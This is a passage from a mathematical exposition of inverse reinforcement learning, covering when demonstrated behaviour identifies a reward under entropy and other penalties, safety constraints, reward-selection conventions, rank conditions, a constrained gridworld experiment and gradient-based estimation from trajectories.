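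The same thing happens with several states. Suppose the agent in the two-state example must spend no more than $\tfrac58$ of its time in state 2. The observed agent spends exactly $\tfrac58$ of its time there, so the constraint is active. The constraint's cost is 1 for both actions in state 2, so a multiple of it has the same form as a reward for steps that begin in state 2. Every such reward of $2\log3$ or more therefore explains the behaviour. If the true reward is 4, the number $\xi$ in the formula is $4-2\log3\approx1.80$. This is the shadow price of the constraint, the rate at which the agent's best return would rise if the limit were slightly higher.

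The reward of $2\log3$ reproduces the agent's behaviour even though it ignores the constraint. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for any strictly convex penalty, a constrained agent with reward $r$ behaves exactly like an unconstrained agent with reward $r-\sum_i\xi_i\psi_i$, for suitable multipliers $\xi_i$. They add that the analyst's class of candidate rewards must be rich enough to contain this altered reward, and that the altered reward may predict badly once the constraint changes. Without the limit in the two-state example, the agent with the true reward of 4 heads for state 2 with probability 88% and spends 69% of its time there, while the reward of $2\log3$ still predicts 75% and 62.5%. In the paper's gridworld experiment, rewards learned without the constraints also did worst after the constraints were removed.

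Strict convexity is essential to the equivalence. The paper gives a counterexample with no penalty, a reward of $(0,1)$ and the same cap of $\tfrac34$ on the second action. The best the agent can do is $(\tfrac14,\tfrac34)$. The price of the constraint is 1, so the altered reward is $(0,0)$, for which every behaviour is optimal, including those that break the cap. (The paper puts the optimal value of this problem at $\tfrac12$. It is $\tfrac34$.)

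An active constraint doesn't always enlarge the explaining set. If the cost is itself a shaping term, every behaviour incurs the same total, so the constraint allows either every behaviour or none, and the cone it adds already lies inside $U$. The formula also requires an occupancy measure that is positive everywhere and satisfies all the constraints. Banning an action outright leaves no such measure, and the formula then gives a wrong answer. For example, with one state, Shannon entropy and a ban on the second action, the only permitted behaviour is $(1,0)$, so every reward explains it. But the entropy penalty has no subgradient at $(1,0)$, so the formula returns the empty set. Deleting banned actions from the model first avoids this error. Slater's condition as published doesn't exclude this case, for the reason given earlier.

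### States the agent never visits

One of the two reasons a state can have zero frequency is that no policy reaches it. Its rewards then make no difference, and each such state adds $|A|-1$ free directions to the explaining set beyond those from shaping. An analyst can find these states from the transition law and the starting distribution alone and remove them from the model.

The other possibility is that the agent can reach the state but avoids it. Shannon entropy rules this out, as noted earlier, but a sparse penalty does not. The rewards in an avoided state aren't entirely free, because they must not make the state attractive.

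Suppose the agent in the two-state world always starts in state 2 and stays there. The reward in state 2 is 4 per step whichever action it takes, and the penalty in each state is half the squared norm. After the penalty of $\tfrac12$ per step, staying forever is worth 7. For the agent never to move, the value of staying must exceed the value of moving by at least 1, so the best return from state 1 can be at most 5. This holds if all rewards in state 1 are zero, and also if the reward there is 0 for staying and −10 for leaving. Both rewards explain the observed behaviour, but an agent placed in state 1 would return to state 2 immediately under the first and never leave state 1 under the second. A reward of up to 3 for staying in state 1 would also be consistent with the observations.

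The gradient formula from the previous section is undefined in an unvisited state because it divides by the state's total frequency, which is zero. Each state contributes $\nu(s)\,h(p)$ to $\bar h$, where $p$ is the policy there. At $\nu(s)=0$, a vector $g$ of rewards for the state's actions satisfies the subgradient inequality exactly when $h(p)\ge g\cdot p$ for every distribution $p$, which is equivalent to $h^*(g)\le0$. The subdifferential therefore allows any such $g$ in each unvisited state. The usual convention of a uniform policy in unvisited states selects one of these vectors, so software that applies the convention and then the gradient formula returns a valid reward. But the entries for unvisited states come from the convention and carry no information about the agent.

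### Behaviour that no finite reward explains

Under a steep penalty, no reward explains behaviour with zeros in it, as the logit showed at its endpoints. The 2023 paper states the general version, that under such a penalty the subdifferential is empty at every point of the relative boundary of $\mathcal M$.

Rewards can still come arbitrarily close to explaining such behaviour. An agent that always picks the second action when the gap is $y$ falls short of the optimal regularised return by $\log(1+e^{-y})$. This shortfall is 0.127 for a gap of 2, 0.0067 for a gap of 5 and 0.000045 for a gap of 10. Its infimum is zero, which no finite gap attains. A program that searches for a reward by reducing the shortfall will therefore keep increasing the gap for as long as it runs. Rewards that keep growing during such a search are a sign that the agent in the data never takes some action.

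The assumed penalty therefore strongly affects what an analyst should conclude from "the agent never picks the first action". With no penalty, the gap is zero or more. With half the squared norm, it is at least 1, and with Shannon entropy, no gap can explain the behaviour. In that last case the model has to change, unless the record is too short to contain a rare choice, which is an estimation problem. If the action is impossible or forbidden, it should not be in the model. If the agent could choose it but never would, the penalty isn't steep.

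### Without a penalty

With no penalty, only the normal cone is left. If there are no safety constraints either, the formula becomes

$$r(s,a)=\eta(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\eta(s')-\zeta(s,a),$$

where $\zeta(s,a)\ge0$, with equality for every pair that the agent uses. If the agent visits every state, $\eta$ is its value function and $\zeta(s,a)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ once and behaving as usual afterwards.

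For the agent that always heads for state 2 in the running example, this reduces to two inequalities. The reward for staying in state 1 must be at most half the sum of the rewards for the two actions the agent takes. The reward for moving out of state 2 must be at most 1.5 times the reward for staying there, minus half the reward for moving out of state 1. Cao and colleagues mention a construction that gives positive rewards to the observed actions and zero to all others. It succeeds here when the reward for moving out of state 1 is at most three times the reward for staying in state 2. A reward of 50 for the move therefore requires at least 16.7 for staying, so the earlier choice of 1 was far too small.

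Ng and Russell gave the corresponding description in 2000 for rewards that depend only on the state. Let $R$ be the vector of state rewards, $P_\pi$ the transition matrix under the observed deterministic policy and $P_a$ the matrix for always taking action $a$. Their condition is

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every action }a,$$

with the inequality holding in each state. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the value function of the policy, so the condition means that no single deviation leads to a better next state on average. In the example, the values are $R_1+R_2$ in state 1 and $2R_2$ in state 2, and the condition reduces to $R_2\ge R_1$. Half of all possible state rewards pass, along with the constant rewards on the dividing line. Ng and Russell's condition applies to every state, including those that the agent never visits, so it can be stricter than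 optimality of the occupancy measure.

Because most of these sets of rewards are so large, some researchers prefer to work with the whole set. In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021), Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues characterise all the rewards for which the demonstrator is optimal instead of adding a criterion to select one.

The unregularised problem is the limit of the regularised one as $\tau$ shrinks to zero, though the limit is smoother for some penalties than for others. With $\tau$ times half the squared norm, the rewards that explain the agent that always heads for state 2 satisfy $R_2-R_1\ge2\tau$, which tends to Ng and Russell's $R_2\ge R_1$. With Shannon entropy of strength $\tau$, no finite reward explains this agent for any positive $\tau$, but every reward in the half-plane does at $\tau=0$. Nearly deterministic agents show how these two results fit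 together. In the one-state problem with $\tau=0.1$, a gap of 2 gives the worse action a probability of about $2\times10^{-9}$, and a gap of 3 gives it about $10^{-13}$. The pairing is still one-to-one, so the probabilities distinguish the two gaps in principle, but nobody could measure the difference in practice. The analyst is left with the same lower bound as in the unregularised problem.

### Continuous states and actions

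With continuous states or actions, every individual action usually has probability zero, so we can't infer anything from a zero alone. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) work out the Shannon case for very general spaces, with a finite number of steps $T$ and bounded rewards that may vary with time. They measure entropy relative to a fixed reference measure on the actions, such as length on an interval of steering angles. The softmax formula still holds, but $p_t(a\mid s)=e^{(q_t(s,a)-V_t(s))/\tau}$ is now the density of the optimal policy with respect to that measure.

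Because the rewards are bounded, this density is always positive and finite, so the optimal agents for any two rewards assign probability zero to the same sets of trajectories. These null sets depend on the dynamics, the starting distribution and the reference measure, but not on the reward. The analyst can therefore refer to "almost every" state and action before knowing the reward.

The one-to-one pairing survives with one amendment. Two rewards lead to the same distribution over trajectories exactly when they differ by a shaping term plus a function that is zero except on a null set. The proof compares the optimal densities for a reward $r$ and a changed reward $r+k$. If $\eta_t$ is the resulting change in the optimal value function, then

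$$\tau\log\frac{p^{\,r+k}_t(a\mid s)}{p^{\,r}_t(a\mid s)}=k_t(s,a)+\mathbb E\big[\eta_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\mid s,a\big]-\eta_t(s).$$

If the trajectories have the same distribution, the left side is zero almost everywhere, so $k$ is a shaping term almost everywhere. If the two densities agree at every point, including points the agent reaches with probability zero, $k$ is exactly a shaping term. In a finite problem, the null sets consist of the states the agent cannot reach at a given time, so the amendment is the continuous counterpart of the check for unreachable states.

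The optimal policy is also unique up to a null set. The policy given by the density above is optimal from every state, whereas one that maximises only the expected return from the starting distribution may differ from it on such a set.

A bounded reward still cannot make deterministic behaviour optimal. An agent that always steers at one exact angle, for example, has no density with respect to length, so its entropy is minus infinity. A bounded reward also cannot explain an agent whose density approaches zero or infinity somewhere in its range, because the reward would have to contain $\tau\log p$, which is then unbounded.

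For rewards that are linear in a list of features, $r=\sum_j\theta_j\phi_j$, the paper reduces the question to a matrix, the Hessian of the optimal return with respect to $\theta$. This matrix is $1/\tau$ times the expected sum, over the $T$ steps, of the pairwise products of the features' advantages. Each feature's advantage is computed under the optimal policy, with the feature as the reward and no penalty. A change in $\theta$ leaves the behaviour unchanged exactly when the matrix maps that change to zero. If the matrix is invertible, the behaviour determines every coefficient, and the paper uses this invertibility to bound the error of estimates from demonstrations.

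In the one-state problem with one step and a separate coefficient for each action's reward, the matrix is

$$\frac{x(1-x)}{\tau}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

It sends only the multiples of $(1,1)$ to zero, so the gap is identifiable and the overall level of the rewards is not.

With the entropy penalty, the matrix sends the same directions to zero for every $\theta$, so an analyst can test a set of features at any convenient $\theta$ before collecting data. This fails when the penalty is half the squared norm. The second derivative of the optimal return with respect to the gap is then $\tfrac12$ for gaps between $-1$ and 1 and zero outside that range. A test at a gap of 0 would pass, but the behaviour of an agent with a gap of 2 would show only that its gap is at least 1.

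## Choosing one reward from the class

Even when the correspondence is one-to-one, the behaviour determines only a class of rewards with $|S|$ free dimensions, so a user who wants a single reward function has to pick one from the class.

Shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so the difference in return between any two policies is the same under every reward in the class. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) concludes that an analyst who only wants to compare policies, with the transition law and discount factor unchanged, can use $\log\pi$ as the reward. The choice of reward matters for interpreting individual reward values, or for predicting what the agent would do with a different discount factor or different dynamics.

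Some rules select exactly one reward from every class. No behaviour can be evidence against such a rule, so it is a convention, like measuring height from sea level. Other rules restrict which rewards the analyst will consider, so a class may contain no admissible reward. These rules are assumptions about the agent that can be false.

### Conventions

In Cao and colleagues' formula for the explaining rewards, here with $\tau=1$,

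$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s'),$$

the value function $V$ is free, so a convention is a rule for choosing it.

The simplest choice is $V=0$, which makes the reward $\log\pi$. We can compute this reward from the observed policy alone, but it implies that the agent finds every state equally good, which few people would believe of a real agent.

Econometricians usually fix the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action. Kang gives Rust's bus-engine model as the standard case. There the anchor is replacing the engine, and in Kang's account the modeller specifies its payoff instead of estimating it. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that fixing these payoffs determines all the other rewards. Suppose the anchor $a_s$ has reward zero in every state. Setting $a=a_s$ in the formula above and rearranging gives

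$$V(s)=-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_s)V(s').$$

This is the equation for the value of always taking the anchor action while collecting $-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)$ at each step. It is linear, and its solution is unique because $\gamma<1$. Substituting this solution into the formula gives the reward of every other action.

If staying is the anchor in the running example, the values are $\log16$ in state 1 and $\log\tfrac{16}{9}$ in state 2. The reward is $2\log3$ for moving out of state 1 and $-2\log3$ for moving out of state 2. The state-based reward expresses the agent's preference for state 2 at every step, whereas this reward expresses it only when the agent enters or leaves that state.

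Kang calls the anchor rule a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit the preferences the model can represent. This is correct for behaviour in the original environment, but the resulting reward may not be close to the agent's true one. If the anchor's true reward is the same in every state, the rule only shifts all rewards by a constant. Otherwise, the error is a non-constant shaping term, which we cannot detect from the demonstrations.

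*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the anchor rule. The analyst chooses a reference distribution $\omega(a\mid s)$ over actions and a target $g(s)$, and requires that $\sum_a\omega(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=g(s)$ in every state. Averaging the formula for $r$ over $\omega$ gives another linear equation with one solution:

$$V(s)=g(s)-\sum_a\omega(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{a,s'}\omega(a\mid s)P(s'\mid s,a)V(s').$$

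Putting all the weight on one action gives the anchor rule. Uniform weights with $g=0$ make the rewards in each state sum to zero. Setting $\omega=\pi$ and $g(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the zero-value reward. Changing from one convention to another only requires solving a new linear system, since every reward in the class gives the same $\log\pi$.

The target can also come from data. Suppose, as in the paper's medical example, that a separate dataset records patients' outcomes under the same treatment policy, and that the average outcome of a treatment in a given state equals its reward. The analyst can then set $\omega=\pi$ and let $g(s)$ be the average outcome in state $s$. If the outcomes measure what the doctors were pursuing, this rule selects the true reward rather than an arbitrary member of the class. If the doctors also cared about something else, such as cost,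 it selects the wrong reward.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the least-squares reward, which has the smallest sum of squares when weighted by the long-run frequencies of the expert's state-action pairs. They say that this selects a canonical representative but doesn't remove the ambiguity between equivalent rewards. The choice gives estimation a definite target, so estimation error is well defined.

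A simple rule of this type, which may differ in detail from theirs, picks the reward in the class with the smallest weighted sum of squares. The agent in the example spends three quarters of its time in state 2 in the long run, so the weights for staying and moving are $\tfrac1{16}$ and $\tfrac3{16}$ in state 1, and $\tfrac9{16}$ and $\tfrac3{16}$ in state 2. Minimising over the two potentials gives rewards of $-0.9\log3$, $-0.1\log3$, $0.3\log3$ and $-0.5\log3$, in the same order. With equal weights, the rewards would be $-0.6\log3$, $0.2\log3$, $0.6\log3$ and $-0.2\log3$.

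The table compares five conventions for this agent. The last column gives the probability that the agent would head for state 2, from either state, if it kept the same reward but gave future rewards no weight ($\gamma=0$).

| Convention | Stay in 1 | Move from 1 | Stay in 2 | Move from 2 | Heads for 2 if γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero values | −1.386 | −0.288 | −0.288 | −1.386 | 75% |
| Staying earns 0 | 0 | 2.197 | 0 | −2.197 | 90% |
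| Moving earns 0 | −0.732 | 0 | 0.732 | 0 | 68% |
| Rewards sum to 0 in each state | −0.549 | 0.549 | 0.549 | −0.549 | 75% |
| Smallest weighted squares | −0.989 | −0.110 | 0.330 | −0.549 | 71% |

The state-based reward, which gives $2\log3$ for either action in state 2, predicts 50%. All six rewards explain the observed behaviour perfectly, so further demonstrations from the same environment could not help to choose between these predictions. Anyone who makes such a prediction with a reward chosen by convention is assuming that the convention picks the right reward.

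### Rewards that depend only on the state

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state, a common restriction, rules out almost every behaviour. A state-only reward has $|S|$ entries, and adding a constant to all of them does not change the resulting behaviour, so these rewards cover at most $|S|-1$ dimensions of behaviour. The full set of behaviours has $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions, which is larger whenever there are at least two actions. With 36 states and 4 actions, state-only rewards cover at most 35 of 108 dimensions. A policy drawn at random therefore has a state-only explanation with probability zero.

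In the two-state example, state-only rewards produce a one-parameter family of behaviours, while behaviours in general have two parameters, one for each state. Let the state rewards be $R_1$ and $R_2$. Both states offer the same two destinations, and the immediate reward doesn't depend on the choice, so the log-odds of heading for state 2 equal $\tfrac12(V_2-V_1)$ from either state. A state-only reward can therefore explain the behaviour only if the probability of heading for state 2 is the same from both states. Conversely, if the log-odds are $\ell$ in both states, then $V_2-V_1=R_2-R_1$, and any rewards with $R_2-R_1=2\ell$ explain the behaviour. The agent in the example meets this condition because it was constructed to. If it headed for state 2 with probability 0.75 from state 1 and 0.70 from state 2, no state-only reward would explain its behaviour.

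Failing this test would rule out a state-only reward, but passing it does not confirm one, because the reward of $\log3$ per step toward state 2 explains the same behaviour and depends on the action.

When a state-only explanation exists, it may not be unique. According to Kang, the condition for uniqueness up to a constant is that any function $\eta$ whose expected next value never depends on the action is constant. Suppose that day and night alternate at every step whatever the agent does. A bonus for every daytime state then has no effect on behaviour, so the data can't rule it out. Randomness can also make different rewards indistinguishable. If a coin flip decides whether the agent lands in room A or room B each time it enters the building, raising the reward in A and lowering it by the same amount in B doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

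Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, depends on this restriction. The method trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of a learning agent, using a score of the form $g(s)+\gamma\eta(s')-\eta(s)$. Here $g$ is meant to recover the reward and $\eta$ to absorb the shaping. Kang proves that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant, but under demanding conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, the transitions must be deterministic, and training must reach its exact optimum. The transitions must also connect the states in the following sense. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from a common state. The agent must be able to enter every state, and a chain of links must join any two. The world of alternating day and night fails this last requirement, because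 no state leads to both a day state and a night state.

Random transitions cause a further problem for the method. At the optimum, the score must equal $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which doesn't depend on the next state $s'$. But $\eta(s')$ generally does, so there may be no score of the required form that fits.

### Linear families and the rank condition

More generally, an analyst can assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r=\Phi w$, where each column of the matrix $\Phi$ is a feature. If two such rewards explain the same behaviour, their difference lies in both $U$ and the span of the features. If these two spaces intersect only at zero, the rewards must be equal.

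Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this for strictly convex, steep penalties and include safety constraints. With the constraint costs as the columns of a matrix $\Psi$, their condition is

$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\Phi,\ E-\gamma P,\ \Psi]=\operatorname{rank}\Phi+\operatorname{rank}\,[E-\gamma P,\ \Psi].$$

If the condition holds and some reward in the family explains the behaviour, no other reward in the family does. An analyst who knows the transition law can check the condition before collecting demonstrations. Without constraints, $\Psi$ drops out, and the condition is that the family meets $U$ only at zero. With constraints, the family must also avoid every combination of shaping terms and constraint costs. This requirement is stronger than necessary, because only the active constraints create ambiguity, and only in one direction.

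$U$ takes up $|S|$ of the $|S||A|$ dimensions, so a family that satisfies the condition can have at most $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent features, and fewer when there are constraints. It also can't contain a constant reward, since constants lie in $U$. A family that fails only for this reason is still usable, because it determines the reward up to a constant.

In the two-state example, a family of two features can fail even though each feature passes alone. The first feature is 1 for every step beginning in state 2, and the second is 1 for every step toward state 2. Twice the first minus the second is a shaping term, so an analyst using both could not tell a weight of $2\log3$ on the first from a weight of $\log3$ on the second. If there is also a limit on the time spent in state 2, as in the previous section, the first feature fails even alone, because it is the same vector as the constraint's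 cost.

The rank condition guarantees that at most one reward in the family explains the behaviour, but that reward may not be the agent's true one. A smaller family satisfies the condition more easily but is less likely to contain the true reward.

### The constrained gridworld

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the condition in a grid of 36 cells, where the agent can move up, down, left or right. An action takes the agent to the intended cell 90% of the time and to a random neighbouring cell otherwise. The expert's reward is 0.5 in two cells and zero elsewhere, and the penalty is Shannon entropy with $\tau=1$. Two safety constraints each limit the time the agent spends in a rectangle of cells to 2%.

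They compared two reward families, one with a feature for each of the 20 boundary cells and one with a feature for each of all 36 cells. For each family, they inferred a reward once with the constraints in the model and once without them. All four inferences used the expert's exact occupancy measure, so there was no sampling error. The table shows how much regularised return, measured with the expert's true reward, an agent loses by optimising the inferred reward instead.

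| Constraints in the inference | Features | Loss with constraints in force | Loss after lifting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 20 | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Included | 36 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Ignored | 20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignored | 36 | 0.010 | 0.59 |

For scale, the return can't exceed $0.5+\log4\approx1.89$ in this world, so losses of 0.29 and 0.59 are large.

The paper reports that the family of 20 satisfies the rank condition and the family of 36 does not. The larger family has to fail because giving every cell the same weight produces a constant reward. That would be harmless on its own, but the larger family also contains the two constraint costs, which are 1 on the restricted cells and zero elsewhere. While a constraint is active, a higher reward on its cells doesn't change the behaviour, but once the constraint is removed, the extra reward makes the agent more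 likely to go there. This accounts for the jump from $2.1\times10^{-10}$ to $1.7\times10^{-3}$. The second number is still small, but this wasn't guaranteed, because much larger rewards on those cells would have explained the expert equally well.

When the inference ignored the constraints, the larger reward family matched the expert more closely than the smaller one with the constraints in force, but did worse without them. The larger family can reproduce the constraints' effect by lowering the reward on the restricted cells, but an agent with that reward keeps avoiding those cells after the constraints are removed. In theory, the match under the constraints should be exact, because the family contains the expert's reward minus the right multiples of the constraint costs. The loss of 0.010 probably remains because the optimisation stopped too early.

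### Preferring sparse rewards

In a second experiment, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour kept all 36 features and instead bounded either the L1 norm of the weights by 1 or their L2 norm (the root of the sum of squares) by $1/\sqrt2$. They inferred rewards from samples of 10 to 10,000 trajectories. The L1 bound gave rewards much closer to the expert's. They attribute this to the sparsity of the expert's reward, which has only two non-zero weights.

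The expert's two weights of 0.5 have an L1 norm of 1 and an L2 norm of $1/\sqrt2$, so both bounds were just large enough to include the true reward. An analyst studying a real agent would have to guess the bound. The experiment supports assuming sparsity when the reward is sparse and its size is known, but it does not show that the L1 norm is better in general.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses sparsity to identify rewards, along with assumptions about rank. In the two-state example, sparsity alone does not identify one reward. Six rewards in the class have two non-zero entries, one for each possible pair, and none has fewer. They include the reward for each step toward state 2, the reward for each step from state 2, and both anchor rewards. Of the six, the reward with the smallest L1 norm gives nothing for moving, −0.732 for staying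 in state 1, and 0.732 for staying in state 2.

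## Estimating the reward from demonstrations

An analyst with real data has only a finite number of recorded trajectories, not the exact occupancy measure $\mu$. The usual estimate averages their discounted counts. For $n$ trajectories of $L$ steps each,

$$\hat\mu(s,a)=\frac{1-\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^t\,\mathbb 1\{s_t^i=s,\ a_t^i=a\}.$$

The entries sum to $1-\gamma^L$ rather than 1, because each record stops after $L$ steps. With $\gamma=0.9$, records of 42 steps miss about 1.2% of the total.

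We can estimate the reward by looking for one under which the recorded behaviour is as close to optimal as possible. Applying the inverse map directly to $\hat\mu$ would treat $\hat\mu$ as exact, but it usually violates the flow equations slightly, and near the boundary of $\mathcal M$ the inverse map turns small errors in behaviour into large errors in reward.

### Suboptimality as a loss

The natural measure is suboptimality, the slack in the Fenchel–Young inequality:

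$$f^*(r)+f(\mu)-r\cdot\mu.$$

As a function of $r$, it has the properties one would want from a loss:

- It is convex, because $f^*$ is convex and the other terms are affine in $r$. Every local minimum is therefore a global one.
- It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $r\in\partial f(\mu)$, that is, when $r$ explains the behaviour.
- Its gradient is $\nabla f^*(r)-\mu$, the optimal occupancy for $r$ minus the observed occupancy.

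A step against the gradient raises the reward of state-action pairs that the observed agent visits more often than the optimal agent for $r$ does, and lowers the reward of pairs it visits less often.

The term $f(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $r$, so we can drop it. This is convenient, since $f(\hat\mu)$ is infinite whenever $\hat\mu$ lies outside $\mathcal M$. What remains is to minimise $f^*(r)-r\cdot\hat\mu$ over a convex family of rewards $\mathcal R$, or, with the conjugate written out,

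$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \max_{\mu'\in\mathcal M}\ \ r\cdot(\mu'-\hat\mu)-\bar h(\mu').$$

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove that if $\hat\mu$ is exact and $\mathcal R$ contains a reward that explains it, the solutions are precisely the rewards in $\mathcal R$ that explain it. If $\mathcal R$ contains none, the solutions are the rewards for which the behaviour is least suboptimal.

### The algorithm

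Projected gradient descent on this loss alternates between the forward problem and a small change to the reward:

1. Choose a convex family $\mathcal R$, a starting reward $r$ in it and a step size $\alpha$.
2. Solve the regularised Bellman equation for $r$ to get the optimal policy.
3. Compute that policy's occupancy measure from the flow equations. If the transition law is unknown but a simulator is available, run the policy and count.
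4. Subtract $\hat\mu$ to get the gradient $g$.
5. Replace $r$ by $r-\alpha g$. If the result lies outside $\mathcal R$, move it to the nearest point of $\mathcal R$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until $g$ is small or the loss stops falling. Return the last reward, or the average of all the rewards if the gradients are noisy.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) analyse a version of the algorithm that uses an approximate forward solver and simulated trajectories, and searches over rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The algorithm returns the average of the rewards from all rounds. Because the loss is convex, the loss of this average is at most the average of the individual losses. For one expert, $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds and $\log(|S||A|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, up to constant factors, are enough to return a reward under which the expert is at most $\varepsilon$-suboptimal,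 with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The table shows the algorithm's progress on the running example, using the exact $\mu$, an unrestricted reward, a starting reward of zero and $\alpha=4$.

| Step | Stay in 1 | Move from 1 | Stay in 2 | Move from 2 | Heads for 2, from 1 / from 2 | Suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% / 50% | 0.131 |
| 1 | −0.625 | 0.125 | 0.875 | −0.375 | 74.5% / 82.8% | 0.012 |
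| 2 | −0.608 | 0.205 | 0.599 | −0.197 | 73.3% / 73.0% | 0.0009 |
| 3 | −0.642 | 0.203 | 0.676 | −0.237 | 74.5% / 75.8% | 0.0001 |
| Limit | −0.659 | 0.220 | 0.659 | −0.220 | 75% / 75% | 0 |

The limit is the reward with the smallest unweighted sum of squares, one of the conventions from the previous section. Here the convention results from the search itself, not from an explicit choice. The gradient is a difference of two occupancy measures, so it is perpendicular to the shaping subspace $U$ and the search never moves along $U$. The same search started from a different reward would end at the member of the class closest to that reward. Two analysts with the same data can therefore report different rewards only because they initialised their programs differently.

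### When the data violate the flow equations

Sampling error can leave the loss without a minimum. Suppose the running example's trajectories are long and the action frequencies are exactly right, but 60 of 100 trajectories happen to start in state 2, compared with 50 expected under the model. Adding a shaping term with potential $c$ in state 2 and zero in state 1 raises $f^*(r)$ by $0.25c$ and $r\cdot\hat\mu$ by $0.30c$. The loss falls by $0.05c$, and $c$ can be arbitrarily large. The optimal behaviour is the same for every $c$, so an optimiser can keep lowering the loss forever without improving the fit to the demonstrated behaviour.

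The same thing happens whenever $\hat\mu$ violates the flow equations, whether because of random starts, random transitions or truncated records. One remedy is to estimate the policy from the counts and compute its occupancy measure under the known dynamics, which puts the estimate back in $\mathcal M$. Another is to remove the component of each gradient that lies in $U$. A third is to bound the reward family.

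### Matching occupancies

The effect of a bound is easier to see after exchanging the minimum and the maximum. Sion's minimax theorem allows this because $\mathcal M$ is compact and convex and the objective is linear in $r$ and concave in $\mu'$:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\max_{\mu'\in\mathcal M}\ \big[r\cdot(\mu'-\hat\mu)-\bar h(\mu')\big]=-\min_{\mu'\in\mathcal M}\Big[\bar h(\mu')+\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ r\cdot(\hat\mu-\mu')\Big].$$

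The problem on the right is a search over behaviours for an occupancy measure that has a low penalty and is close to the data, where the distance is the largest difference in reward that any member of $\mathcal R$ assigns to the two. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon used this approach in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), and Umar Syed and Robert Schapire had used a related formulation in 2007. The reward now penalises mismatch with the data, and someone who only wants to imitate the agent can ignore it.

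If $\mathcal R$ contains every reward, the distance is zero when $\mu'=\hat\mu$ and infinite otherwise. The two must then match exactly, which is impossible if $\hat\mu$ lies outside $\mathcal M$. This is also why the loss had no minimum.

Bounding the family of rewards makes the distance finite. For rewards $r=\Phi w$ with a norm of $w$ at most 1, the 2023 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gives the distance as the dual norm of $\Phi^\top(\mu'-\hat\mu)$, the vector of differences in average feature values. This is the L2 norm of the differences if the bound on $w$ is in L2, and the largest absolute difference if it is in L1. With the L1 bound, the solution may therefore have small errors in many features but no large error in any of them.

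The bound also pulls the estimate towards the behaviour with the lowest penalty. In the running example, the absolute values of any reward that explains the behaviour sum to at least 1.46. If we restrict this sum to 1, the best reward is about −0.37 for staying in state 1, 0.63 for staying in state 2 and zero for moving. The optimal agent for this reward heads for state 2 with probability 0.66 from state 1 and 0.71 from state 2, compared with 0.75 in the data. This difference is an error when the data are exact, but the bound can help when there are few data. For example, suppose an agent in a one-state problem picks the first action ten times out of ten. Without a bound, the search raises the reward gap forever. A bound of 2 on the gap gives an estimate of 2 and a predicted probability of 0.88 for the first action.

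### Suboptimality as a distance between policies

For a steep penalty, suboptimality is the Bregman divergence of $\bar h$, the tangent-plane gap that Neu and colleagues computed for the entropy penalty. Let $\mu_r=\nabla f^*(r)$ be the optimal occupancy for $r$. The suboptimality of $\mu$ is

$$r\cdot(\mu_r-\mu)-\bar h(\mu_r)+\bar h(\mu).$$

Since $r$ explains $\mu_r$, it differs from $\nabla\bar h(\mu_r)$ by a shaping term, and shaping terms have zero product with $\mu_r-\mu$. So we may replace $r$ by the gradient, which gives

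$$\bar h(\mu)-\bar h(\mu_r)-\nabla\bar h(\mu_r)\cdot(\mu-\mu_r)=D_{\bar h}(\mu,\mu_r).$$

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this in the 2024 paper, extending a result that Jincheng Mei and co-authors had for the entropy penalty. Substituting the earlier formula for $\nabla\bar h$ breaks the divergence up by state:

$$D_{\bar h}(\mu,\mu_r)=\sum_s\nu(s)\Big[h(\pi_s)-h(\pi_{r,s})-\nabla h(\pi_{r,s})\cdot(\pi_s-\pi_{r,s})\Big],$$

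where $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy for $r$ and $\nu$ holds the observed agent's state frequencies. For Shannon entropy the bracket is $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy, from $\pi_{r,s}$ to $\pi_s$. The loss therefore penalises disagreement in proportion to how often the observed agent visits a state. In a state that it never enters, disagreement costs nothing.

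The order of the arguments matters. Under a reward of zero, the agent in the running example has suboptimality 0.131, the first entry in the table's last column. With the two policies' roles exchanged, the coin-flipping agent has suboptimality 0.144 under that agent's reward.

### The connection with maximum likelihood

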